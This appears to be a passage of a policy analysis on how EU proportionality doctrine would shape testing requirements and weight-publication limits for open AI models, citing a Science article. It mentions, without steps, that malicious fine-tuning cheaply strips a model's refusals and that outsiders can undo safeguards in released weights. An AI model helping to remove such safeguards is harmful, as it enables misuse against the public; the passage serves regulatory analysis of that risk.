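Any testing requirement in the EU must be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science*, divides this principle into three conditions. A measure must be suitable, meaning it achieves a legitimate aim to at least a minimum degree and applies consistently. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. And it must be balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

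These conditions would rule out some cheap, familiar tests. Suppose a regulator wants to know what a skilled group could do with an open model and requires the developer to report how often the model refuses harmful requests. The refusal rate would not show this, because the group would remove the refusals. Malicious fine-tuning costs more but comes much closer to answering the question.

The second condition favours sharing work. If a company fine-tunes an open model for customer service, the regulator could have it rerun a short set of tests and investigate any large change, rather than repeat all the original developer's biology tests. The regulator could learn nearly as much this way, so the full tests would be hard to justify unless the short set missed dangers they would catch.

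Whether a testing requirement is proportionate depends on the cost of the test and the danger of the model. Casper and colleagues estimate that a basic fine-tuning attack costs tens of dollars, so requiring one from a developer about to publish a capable model is a modest burden. Requiring a million-dollar test from everyone who uploads a modified version would be excessive, even if a few of those versions were dangerous.

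No agreed method exists for making these judgements in cases between the extremes. Regulators have some discretion when a decision depends on complex technical evidence, because a reviewing court would be no better placed to weigh that evidence. This discretion lets the Commission require strong tests of open models, but also makes it harder for developers to predict what the Commission will consider enough.

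The *Science* article concerns evaluations, but the same principle would apply if the EU restricted the publication of weights. For the invented model that solves 45 tasks, a regulator could argue that only hosted access would keep misuse below the limit of 20, since outsiders can undo safeguards in the weights. Publishing the model that solves 10 would stay within the limit, so the regulator would have no comparable reason to forbid it.
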